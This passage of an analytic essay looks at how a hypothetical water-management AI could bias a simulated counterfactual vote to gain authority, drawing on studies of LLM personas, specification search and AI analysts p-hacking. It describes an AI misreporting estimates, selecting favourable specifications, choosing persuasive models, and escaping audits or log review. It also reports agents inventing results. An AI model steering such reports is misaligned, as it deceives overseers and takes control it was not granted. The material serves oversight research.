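|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with a short biography | 97 | 12 | 98 |
| Sex, age, education and region only | 89 | 76 | 97 |
| "You are a South Korean citizen" | 19 | 100 | 50 |
| No description | 1 | 100 | 49 |
| Real respondents | 70 | 51 | 53 |

On adaptation, the share ranged from 1 to 97 per cent with the same model, GPT-6-sol. The temperature also varied, from 0 for the full profiles to 1 for the two least detailed descriptions, but this probably explains little of the change. When the full profiles were rerun at a temperature of 1, their average distance from the surveys was still 31 points.

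The adaptation figures overstate how much an AI could change the result by choosing how to simulate the group. A council would be unlikely to accept a simulation that didn't represent its residents, and the two descriptions with personal details gave 97 and 89 per cent, which lead to the same decision. The technology question is more worrying because two methods that many researchers would accept gave opposite majorities, with 12 per cent for the biography and 76 for the bare demographics. More detail did not reliably make the simulations more accurate. Averaged over the eight questions, the personas with biographies were 31 points from the real surveys and those with only demographics were 30 points away. On housing, the one-line "South Korean citizen" description came closest.

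The format of the question mattered just as much. Jang and colleagues normally offered the personas two plain statements. When they used the original Korean questionnaire, which has a longer list of options, the share favouring renewable technology rose from 12 to 94 per cent. Changing the model can also reverse a majority. Support for looser loan limits was 98 and 100 per cent with the two GPT-6 models tested, and between 16 and 39 per cent with the other four.

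A question can also leave little room for choice and still produce a bad estimate. All six models estimated support for flexible working hours over higher parental-leave pay at 80 per cent or more, but the real figure was 61 per cent.

Reweighting the personas to match the population barely changed the results, because the personas also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where one group of real respondents favoured an option more than another group did, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. Personas within the same group were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

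### Simulated discussion

The town's charter allows two weeks for discussion, so the AI also has to estimate how residents would change their minds. The simulated discussions in Jang and colleagues' study looked convincing. The personas answered one another's points, gave more reasons as the discussions went on, and often switched sides. Groups that began evenly split usually ended with a clear majority.

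To test whether the exchange caused this, Jang and colleagues ran a control in which each persona could see only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average split as when the personas could read everything. When asked whether to put the environment ahead of growth, for example, an average of 5.7 of the six personas ended up favoring the environment in both conditions. Individual groups differed somewhat between the conditions, so the other personas' arguments had some effect, but much of the movement happened without them.

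A line in the first prompt reminding each persona which side it had chosen could prevent most changes of side. Over three rounds, 48 per cent of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides without the line, and none did with it. The other five models' personas also changed sides much less when reminded. A modeller could defend including the line because real people remember what they think, or leaving it out because it may push the personas to be stubborn.

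### The Shin-Kori panel

Deliberative polling is a way to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. The organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. The method suits the town's problem because it measures both people's initial views and how those views change.

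In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of real people in the poll's first survey, matching the panel's mix of opinions, sex and age. Each persona included the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side. For the last column, the first discussion prompt also stated the side the real person had chosen in the first survey.

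| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After discussion, with side stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |

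The starting figures ran from 29 to 89 per cent, although the personas came from the same records. After discussion, all six models produced a majority for stopping construction, while the real panel wanted to resume it. Telling each persona which side its real counterpart had originally taken reversed the majority in five of the six. Jang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to personas taking the side they had been given. An AI that had those first answers could defend using them or, if it preferred the other result, leave them out on the grounds that they anchor the discussion.

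Even the label on an argument affected how many personas switched sides. Jang and colleagues showed GPT-6-sol's personas an argument against their own position. When it was labelled as the persona's own last contribution, 93 per cent switched, compared with 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was labelled as an expert's and 18 per cent when it was labelled as another participant's.

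All six models could state the panel's real decision when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors. Jang and colleagues also reran the poll with invented names for the plant and nearby places, in case memory of the event had affected the simulation. This brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real panel, though it changed some models' results a lot. GPT-6-luna's final share in favour of resuming, for example, fell from 45 to 19 per cent.

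The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because the real panel met for three days, with presentations and moderators, while the personas read two short summaries and spoke three times. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than 5 points, the models correctly identified which group was more in favour in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. They were much worse at estimating how many people in each group were in favour, which is needed to predict a close vote.

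### Choosing the direction of change

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used another deliberative poll to study only how opinions change. In 2019, America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated statements from 0 to 10 before and after the event. Five statements were about supporters of the other party, for instance that "those people" don't think clearly. Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points.

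Wali and Tayyab gave five models personas with thirteen facts about each participant, asked the questions, supplied a balanced briefing, and asked again. Hostility changed as follows:

| Group | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The choice of model therefore determines the direction of the change. Someone who wanted to show that discussion would soften the town's opponents could use Llama, and someone who wanted to show that it would harden them could use GPT-5.1. Someone who wanted to show that the two weeks would change little could use DeepSeek. Each could defend the result by pointing to a well-known model and a balanced briefing.

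As in the Shin-Kori comparison, the people and the simulated personas were treated differently. The voters had discussed the issues with one another and heard from experts, while the personas had only read the briefing. This might explain some of the gap between the models' results and the human figure, but not the differences between models, which all read the same material. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek simulated only 100 personas each. The results for Claude and Llama are still precise enough to show a fall, but DeepSeek's change is too small to distinguish from zero.

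The reading material also affected the result. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopaedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, over three times the change in the real participants. With the briefing, GPT-5.1 had shown a rise. Changes meant to improve the simulation helped one model and harmed another. When the personas also saw one another's answers, GPT-5.1's rise shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, but Gemini's exaggerated change grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human one.

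### More accurate simulations

Other studies give better reasons to trust simulated groups. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and predict how each message or question would change their answers. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

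*Nature* published a later version in July 2026. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on it in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 usually got the direction of the effects right but predicted them to be about twice as large as they were. Human forecasters also overestimated them. A high correlation doesn't rule out this error, because it shows only that larger predictions go with larger real effects. If every prediction were exactly double the real effect, the correlation would be perfect. But in a close vote, the doubling could change the predicted result. If a fortnight of discussion would really raise the yes share from 45 to 49 per cent, a model that doubled the effect would predict a majority of 53 per cent.

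Better information about each person also helps. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a persona from every interview. The personas matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Personas built only from demographic facts reached about 70 per cent. A town could interview a few hundred residents this way, but they would already have read two years of the AI's reports, and the AI would have to decide how to subtract the reports' influence from their answers.

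Past survey answers are a cheaper source for building personas. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from the records of a long-running Dutch panel and tested them on later answers from the same people. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 47.8 per cent of the time when given no information about the person. Adding background facts raised this to 50.7 per cent, and adding the most relevant earlier answers raised it to 53.1 per cent. The personas improved much more at matching the distribution of answers across the whole group. On a standard measure where 0 means a perfect match, the gap shrank from 0.53 to 0.31.

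Jia and colleagues found that the choice among three recent models made little difference, which is evidence against the large differences between models in the two deliberative polls. But they used much richer personas and tested answers to ordinary survey questions, without simulating a briefing or a discussion. Good records may therefore limit the AI's freedom to choose the residents' starting views more than its freedom to choose how those views would change. The personas did best on questions where nearly everyone agrees and worst where people differ, so a close vote on an unfamiliar proposal would probably be among the harder cases.

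Another approach is to train the model on people's answers instead of describing people to it. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with individual responses from past experiments. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that, on studies the model had not seen, its answers matched the human distribution 26 per cent better than before the training. The same paper reports that its own system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, on families of opinion surveys it had seen in training. This is far better than Jang and colleagues' personas did on the Korean surveys, although the questions and scoring were different.

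These methods could rule out some of the more implausible specifications, and a council with a good residents' survey could insist that the AI use such methods. But using them also involves choices, such as whom to interview and which surveys to train on. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares personas built from seven demographic facts with personas built from about 175 survey answers. Either number could be higher or lower, and the AI would have to decide which of the residents' past answers are relevant to a water system.

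All of these studies measure how far an estimate can move when someone changes the settings. Researchers chose the settings, and none of the models stood to gain from the result, so the studies can't show whether an AI would engage in specification search, trying several specifications and reporting one because of the answer it gives. The town's AI could also have a narrower or wider range of estimates to choose from than the studies found. The council might reject an old model or a persona without a biography, which would narrow the range. The range could be wider because Cummins varied only four settings at a time, and an AI running its own simulation could vary many more.

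## How choosing among estimates turns uncertainty into bias

Suppose 47 per cent of the town's voters would have voted yes under the charter's procedure, so the proposal would have failed, but nobody knows this figure. The water AI can choose among many specifications, each of which misses the true figure. Suppose also that the misses average to zero, so no specification favours either side. The report can still be badly biased if the AI picks a specification because of its result.

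### The arithmetic of selection

Let $\theta$ be the true yes share and $\varepsilon_i$ the error of specification $i$, so that its estimate is $X_i=\theta+\varepsilon_i$. If the AI runs $n$ specifications and reports the highest result, the average report is

$$E\big[\max_i X_i\big]=\theta+E\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big].$$

Even when each error is zero on average, the largest of several errors is above zero on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best. In its simplest case, which *Optimizer's curse* (2026) reproduces, three options are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the person choosing will on average get less than they expected,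 even though they don't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose the errors in the town example have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The 50 per cent needed for a majority is 0.6 standard deviations above the true 47 per cent, so a specification the council fixed beforehand would wrongly show a majority 27 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when the AI can choose the specification.

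| Specifications tried | Chance that at least one shows a majority | Average highest estimate | Average highest estimate if errors are correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 96% | 54.7% | 52.4% |
| 20 | over 99% | 56.3% | 53.6% |

The second and third columns assume independent errors, which is generous to the AI. Its specifications would share survey data and often a language model, so they would tend to miss in the same direction. In the last column, half the variance of each error is common to all the specifications. The common half raises or lowers every estimate together, so the AI can't exploit it by choosing. If $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $m_n$ the average maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, the average report is

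$$\theta+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n.$$

For 20 specifications $m_n$ is about 1.87, which gives 47 + 5 × 0.71 × 1.87, or 53.6. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows a majority is still about 82 per cent.

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Trying 240 independent specifications instead of 20 would raise the average highest estimate only from 56 to about 61 per cent. The AI also does not need to report its highest figure, since 51 per cent would still unlock the valves and might attract fewer questions. The 5-point error is invented, and simulated groups have varied much more widely in some tests.

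Selection has less effect when the true result is lopsided. If only 40 per cent of voters would have said yes, the chance of finding a majority among 20 independent specifications falls to 37 per cent. If only 30 per cent would have, the chance is almost zero. Choosing also adds no bias when the reason for the choice is unrelated to the answer. An AI that picks the specification with the most recent survey, before seeing any results, is back to a 27 per cent chance of error.

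Each of the 20 specifications could be defensible on its own. The one the AI reports may use the newest survey or the best-known language model, and a reviewer who examined only that one might find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from choosing among them. Statisticians can correct for this if they know what the alternatives were. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the estimates as related and moves the extreme ones towards the rest. A council that receives only one figure doesn't know how far to adjust it.

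### When an AI gains from selecting

Suppose the AI cares only about matching what the town would have decided, and scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Based on its evidence, the chance of a yes is 30 per cent. It can expect to score 0.7 if it acts on a no, but only 0.3 if it convinces itself that the town would have said yes and acts on that. Searching for a favourable specification can therefore only lower its expected score.

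Suppose the AI also values the extra authority, by an amount $b$ on the same scale. Acting on a yes is then worth 0.3 + $b$, which is more than 0.7 once $b$ exceeds 0.4. If the evidence had put the chance of a yes at 45 per cent, a $b$ of just over 0.1 would have been enough. A weak interest in the outcome therefore matters most in close votes, where the AI can also most easily defend either answer. The AI can believe that the town would probably have said no and still report a yes, because its real goal differs from the one it was meant to have.

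In practice the reward may not include matching the group's vote, since the engineers can't score the AI against a vote that never took place. The reward then depends on how much authority the reported estimate gives the AI, not on whether the estimate is right. Only $b$ is left in the calculation, and any positive $b$ favours a yes.

An AI can also gain when its designers leave its prior beliefs or its choice of model open. Armstrong and colleagues define riggable and uninfluenceable processes relative to a fixed prior, and whether the child's question to a parent is riggable or uninfluenceable depends on what the child already believes about the parents' answers. If the agent can rewrite its own prior, the guarantee no longer holds. Being able to rewrite it doesn't give the agent a motive to do so, but if the AI is trying to get a high *calculated* value and can choose its model, it will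 prefer one in which the town loves the proposal, because under that model it can expect both to obey the town and to control the valves. The grid-world agent that avoided asking either parent likewise did well only by its own calculation.

Training can produce the same tilt in an AI that never searches among estimates. Suppose engineers train many versions of the water AI, each with a fixed habit in making estimates, such as dropping undecided residents or trusting complaint letters. The habits push estimates up or down at random, with the same 5-point standard deviation around 47 per cent. Versions that report higher yes shares get authority more often, have fewer leaks and so score better. If training keeps the half with the highest estimates, their average estimate is 51 per cent. Each surviving version runs one specification once and reports the result. Because the selection took place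 during training, a complete log of the final run would contain no discarded estimates and no sign of an intention to mislead.

This last route needs some connection between estimates and scores. If the engineers had trained the AI only on questions where it had no stake, or scored it on its forecasts of real votes, there would have been no reason for training to favour the versions that lean towards yes.

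### A fixed target and a riggable report

The target is what the town would have decided, and none of these cases changes it because it is defined counterfactually. The AI's report is not fixed, however. If the town tells its AI to act on the estimate it reports, the report determines the AI's instructions, and the AI's steps in producing the report become part of how it learns them.

If the AI's policy is to run a specification that the council named in advance, its report has a 27 per cent chance of authorising it to work the valves. If its policy is to run 20 independent specifications and report the highest estimate, the chance is over 99 per cent. A process is riggable by definition if its expected result changes with the policy, so the reported estimate is riggable even though the target is uninfluenceable. This is an inference from the definition, as Armstrong and colleagues don't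 consider an agent that chooses how to do its own calculation.

One of their experiments closely parallels this case, though. Even when the agent with the unrepaired process knew that the mother would say "banker", it walked to her before collecting the money, and so earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. It learned nothing from the detour, which it made because its process gave full weight to the banker's reward only once her answer was on record. An AI that runs 20 simulations to find one with a majority would likewise use computing time to get an answer on record, and would learn very little about the residents.

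### Researcher degrees of freedom

Scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers leave open while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop recruiting participants, whom to exclude and what to adjust for. They illustrated the danger with an experiment on 20 undergraduates, some of whom heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" while the others heard an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates. The result was statistically significant by the usual standard, under which chance alone should produce a false positive no more than 5 per cent of the time.

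Simmons and colleagues then measured how much such freedom raises the rate of false positives. They generated random data with no real effect in it, 15,000 samples for each scenario, and counted how often at least one permitted analysis came out significant. A choice between two outcome measures and their average raised the rate from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Adding ten people to each group when the first test was not significant gave 7.7 per cent, the option of adjusting for gender gave 11.7, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6. With all four of these ordinary choices available, the rate was 60.7 per cent. It was this high even though the analyses in each sample reused much of the same data, which made their errors correlated, as the water AI's would be.

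These choices can be ordinary because the standards for analysing data are loose. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found different rules for discarding responses as "too fast". Some researchers dropped responses quicker than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and others dropped the fastest 2.5 per cent. None of these rules is clearly wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. Simmons and colleagues blame this ambiguity combined with a wish for a particular result, and don't assume bad faith. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that they and many colleagues had dropped measures or participants to reach significance. They had thought this was about as serious as jaywalking, and changed their minds when they saw the simulations.

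An AI may not wish for a particular result as a person does. Psychologists have a great deal of evidence that people read ambiguous information in ways that suit them, but it would take separate experiments to show whether language models do the same when they analyse data. The arithmetic applies either way, because it depends only on how the estimate was chosen.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the same bias can arise when a researcher performs only one analysis. They separate four procedures:

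1. The researcher has only one possible test and runs it.
2. The researcher picks one of several possible tests before seeing the data.
3. The researcher sees the data and runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data looked different.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

The last of these is often called fishing. Gelman and Loken think that the researchers they discuss let the data guide their choice of a single test, and that these researchers hear any criticism as an accusation of fishing. The researchers reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis, but this doesn't show that they would have run the same one on different data.

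Two 2013 studies in *Psychological Science* used different rules to compare women's fertile days with other days. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all the other days, and reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink when most fertile. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each team found a significant result with its own rule. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy didn't search through comparisons for a significant one. But if the women had worn a lot of red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have left those days out, as Durante and colleagues did, and sincerely said they were following the literature.

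In the town, the AI might run one simulation and get a yes share of 46 per cent. It then looks more closely and notices that a third of its personas are under 30, although young residents rarely vote in local elections. It reweights them, gets 51 per cent and stops. The correction is sensible and may well improve the estimate, but if the first simulation had shown 51 per cent, the AI might never have looked more closely.

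This habit alone can cause a large bias. Suppose the AI accepts any estimate that shows a majority and revises any other estimate once, and each revision has a new, independent error of the same typical size. The chance of a majority is 27 per cent on the first attempt. Revision adds 27 per cent of the remaining 73, which brings the total to 47 per cent. If the AI revised every estimate once and reported the second, the chance would be 27 per cent.

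One defence of data-dependent analysis is that scientists should report what they find, including what nobody expected. Gelman and Loken sympathise with this, and they have often changed their own analyses after seeing the data. But they object that the usual measure of significance then loses its stated meaning. They also say that the problem would be small with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error, but none of these conditions holds for a close vote that never took place.

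### Persuading by choice of model

So far the council has simply accepted the AI's figure. A more careful council would ask whether the AI's model explains what everyone already knows about the town. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, studied how well a check of this kind works. In their theory, the persuader and the audience see the same data, and the persuader can't change any of it. The persuader picks a model, meaning an account of how the data relate to whatever the audience wants to know. The audience compares that model with its own default explanation and adopts whichever makes the data more probable. For data $h$, model $m$ and the audience's prior beliefs $\mu_0$ about the possible states of the world $\omega$, this measure of fit is

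$$P(h\mid m,\mu_0)=\int \pi_m(h\mid\omega)\,d\mu_0(\omega),$$

where $\pi_m(h\mid\omega)$ is the probability that the model gives the data in state $\omega$.

Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible. The entrepreneur's chance of success has in fact stayed the same throughout, and the forecast based on all five companies is 57 per cent. A persuader who wants the investment says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Using only those three raises the forecast to 80 per cent.

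The false model also fits better, giving the five results a probability of 8.3 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent under the true model. By this test the investor should believe the persuader. But the false model fits better because the persuader saw the results first and put the break where the failures stopped. A steady success rate can easily produce two failures followed by three successes, though that particular order is not very likely. If the town had voted on five proposals to automate public services, rejecting the first two and accepting the next three, the water AI could likewise argue that the residents had changed their minds after the second vote.

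A persuader can shift beliefs only so far, because a model that explains the data well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, even if an audience will consider any model, the persuader can't raise its belief in a state above its prior belief divided by the probability that its default explanation gives the data. Suppose the council starts with a 30 per cent belief that the town would have voted yes, and its own explanation gives the available records a probability of one half. The AI can't push that belief above 60 per cent. If the council's explanation gives the records a probability of 30 per cent or less, this limit disappears. Noisy records that nobody can explain well therefore help the persuader, and collecting more of them can help it further.

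The audience in the theory is rather naive, since it can't think of new models itself and doesn't allow for the persuader having chosen a model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive when the audience is more suspicious of biased persuaders. Adding a second persuader doesn't guarantee the truth either, because competition favors models that make the past look inevitable, and these tend to leave the audience with its initial beliefs. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina considers a persuader who must offer interpretations before knowing what the audience will observe, but who may offer several. This suggests that making the AI name its models before a survey comes in would not be enough if it could name many of them.

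A counterfactual vote is also hard to estimate because two models can fit every known fact equally well and still predict different results. Suppose the town has chosen the baseline in which the AI gives honest advice. The estimate should keep the effect of what residents learned from the AI's bulletins and remove the effect of the trust that the bulletins gained through flattery. Half the residents read the bulletins, and all of them became both better informed and more trusting, while the other half became neither. In a survey, 62 per cent of readers and 44 per cent of non-readers support the proposal.

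In one model, the readers' extra support comes from trust. Without that trust, readers would vote like everyone else, and the yes share would be 44 per cent. In the other model, the extra support comes from knowledge, which the baseline keeps, so 62 per cent of readers would still support the proposal, and support across the whole town would be 53 per cent. No resident in the survey has the knowledge without the trust, so the data give no basis for choosing between the two models. Finding a few such residents might not help much, because they could be unusual people, such as retired water engineers, and the estimate for the whole town would then depend on them. If the AI uses the knowledge model when trust was the cause, the support it gained through flattery stays in the estimate, and it has a reason to flatter the residents again.

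## Whether AI analysts steer results when they can

The water AI would have a reason to prefer whichever model of the town produces a yes, but it might not act on it. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models work as data analysts. Researchers give an AI a dataset and a hypothesis, then let it write and run its own code and make most of the choices about method. Each analysis costs little, so they can repeat it hundreds of times with different instructions and see how the results change.

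### Disagreement without any pressure

AI analysts disagree even when nobody has told them which result to prefer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 coding agents ten years of trading records for one large American investment fund. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs and correct them when they fail. Each agent worked alone and estimated six yearly trends in the market, such as the change in trading volume. Gao and Xiao measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the estimates.

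That range was only 0.43 percentage points for the gap between buying and selling prices, but 10.69 points for trading volume. Almost all the disagreement about volume came from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Those that added up the dollars traded found a rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Both can be right, since the value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls. The town would have the same problem if it asked about "support" without saying whether it meant support among all residents or among those who would vote.

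The choice of model also largely determined the method. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, and every agent running on Claude Opus used another. Someone who knew this could get the method they preferred by choosing the model, and might never have to defend the method.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise the reports. Many agents changed their measures in response, but the estimates stayed about as far apart as before. When the agents next saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together within some families of measures, mostly because the agents copied those reports. Some of the copying was fairly aimless, as 87 per cent of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement among AI analysts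 that have seen one another's work is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

An AI might not need to change its method to get a different answer. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 480 analyses with six models, repeating each combination of settings ten times. The results varied considerably even between runs with the same task, data and settings.

### Telling the analyst what to find

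In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether instructions could push this disagreement in a chosen direction. They ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their political label more closely. They fixed the quantity to estimate for each question, so the analysts could differ only in how they estimated it. A separate AI auditor then checked every analysis.

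| Instruction | What the analyst was told | Analyses the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | Be rigorous and transparent | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true, and a paper for a top journal depends on this analysis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive defensible method | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but leave this aim out of the report and succeed by any means | 57% |

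Analysts found more support for the hypothesis under the strongest instruction than under the sceptical one, on every question and with all four models. The gap was 34 percentage points on the television news question and 66 on the programming question.

Enthusiastic and sceptical analysts reached only modestly different results, so most of the shift came from the instruction to search, not from the analyst's supposed beliefs. An AI that merely believed the town liked its proposal might therefore tilt its estimate only a little. But the enthusiastic instruction also told the analyst to follow sound practice and be open about the strength of the evidence, which may have limited its bias. The confirmation-seeking instructions did much more than ask for a search. For example, they forbade the analyst to test its model on data it had set aside and told it to prefer statistical methods that made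 the evidence look stronger.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a demanding journal reviewer. It read the full transcript of each analysis, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected about a third of them. Some contained invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. The auditor rejected the work of confirmation-seeking analysts far more often than that of the others. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between results under different instructions but did not close it, because many analysts had searched for a favourable result and still produced an analysis that passed. A town council that saw only the final report would probably do worse than this auditor.

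In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team that had studied the referees. The analysts could depart from it where they saw good reason, but their estimates stayed close to the team's. So a detailed method can keep an analyst's estimate from varying much, at least when nobody is asking for a particular answer.

### Requests that sound legitimate

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two coding agents would p-hack, or fish for a statistically significant result. They gave the agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and put the agents under increasing pressure to find one. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused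 open requests for a significant result as scientific misconduct. But they began to search for one when a prompt described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The search inflated the results most in studies whose design left the analyst the most choices.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the analyst a respectable reason in their confirmation-seeking instructions. They called the task a stress test and asked for "technically defensible" methods. The water AI could easily find a similar reason on its own, since trying other specifications is a good way to check an uncertain estimate. But it would tilt its estimate if it then reported the most favourable result as its answer.

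### Steady estimates, different conclusions

The evidence is mixed. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran 20 analyses under each of three prompts. One was neutral. Another told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and wanted tougher immigration laws. The third told it to try defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 analyses the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

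| Agent | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief changed some of the agents' choices of method but not their average estimate, and the small rise in favourable conclusions could be due to chance. The human teams' results leaned slightly towards their own views on immigration, so the agents were less biased than people on this point.

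When told to select, Claude Code reversed its usual conclusion, although its estimates as a whole hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 19 to 26 per cent, which could be due to chance. Codex barely responded to the same instruction, so a town couldn't assume that its own AI would behave like either one.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that bias in these agents enters through interpretation rather than estimation. This would reassure the town if the council took one figure from a method it had named and applied the majority rule itself, because 49 per cent is not a majority however the AI describes it. It is less reassuring if the AI chooses which figure to report. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per analysis under the neutral prompt, and an agent could report only the most favourable one without changing the full set.

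The agents also wrote plans before they began, and some plans set a rule for what would count as support. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to its leaving such rules out. Twelve of its 20 plans had no rule when it was told to select, compared with nine under the neutral prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 20 conclusions were favourable, including at least 6 of the 8 from plans with a rule. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 plans with a rule led to a favourable conclusion. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan when Claude Code was told to select, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. A rule seems to offer little protection when the analyst who wrote it also decides whether to apply it.

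### When the evidence cannot settle the question

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked the same two products, running on earlier models, to reproduce 221 published results from the original data and code. In ten of these tasks, the result could not be reproduced because the materials were incomplete. When given only the data and code, both agents correctly reported this every time.

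The researchers then added the published paper, which contained the missing figures. Claude Code's accuracy on the ten tasks fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy a figure instead of reporting the problem. When the agents had the paper and were also told to select results close to the published ones, they scored 70 and 60 per cent. The researchers attribute Claude Code's fall from 100 to 70 per cent to the instruction, but its score had already fallen to 63 with the paper alone. Only Codex's further fall suggests that the instruction itself did harm, and ten tasks run three times each are weak evidence for either claim. The water AI could make a similar mistake without any instruction, by giving the result of an old survey as its answer when its evidence couldn't show how residents would have voted.

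Balani and Panda tested only the interpretation of results. They gave an unnamed language model a summary of results and asked it to explain them. The summary described a real effect, a large study with no effect, a study too small to tell, or an apparent difference that disappeared once response length was taken into account. They worded the request neutrally, asked for complete honesty, demanded brutal criticism, or asked for the most persuasive positive case. They collected 30 replies for each of the 16 combinations of summary and request, and a second language model compared the replies with the correct interpretation.

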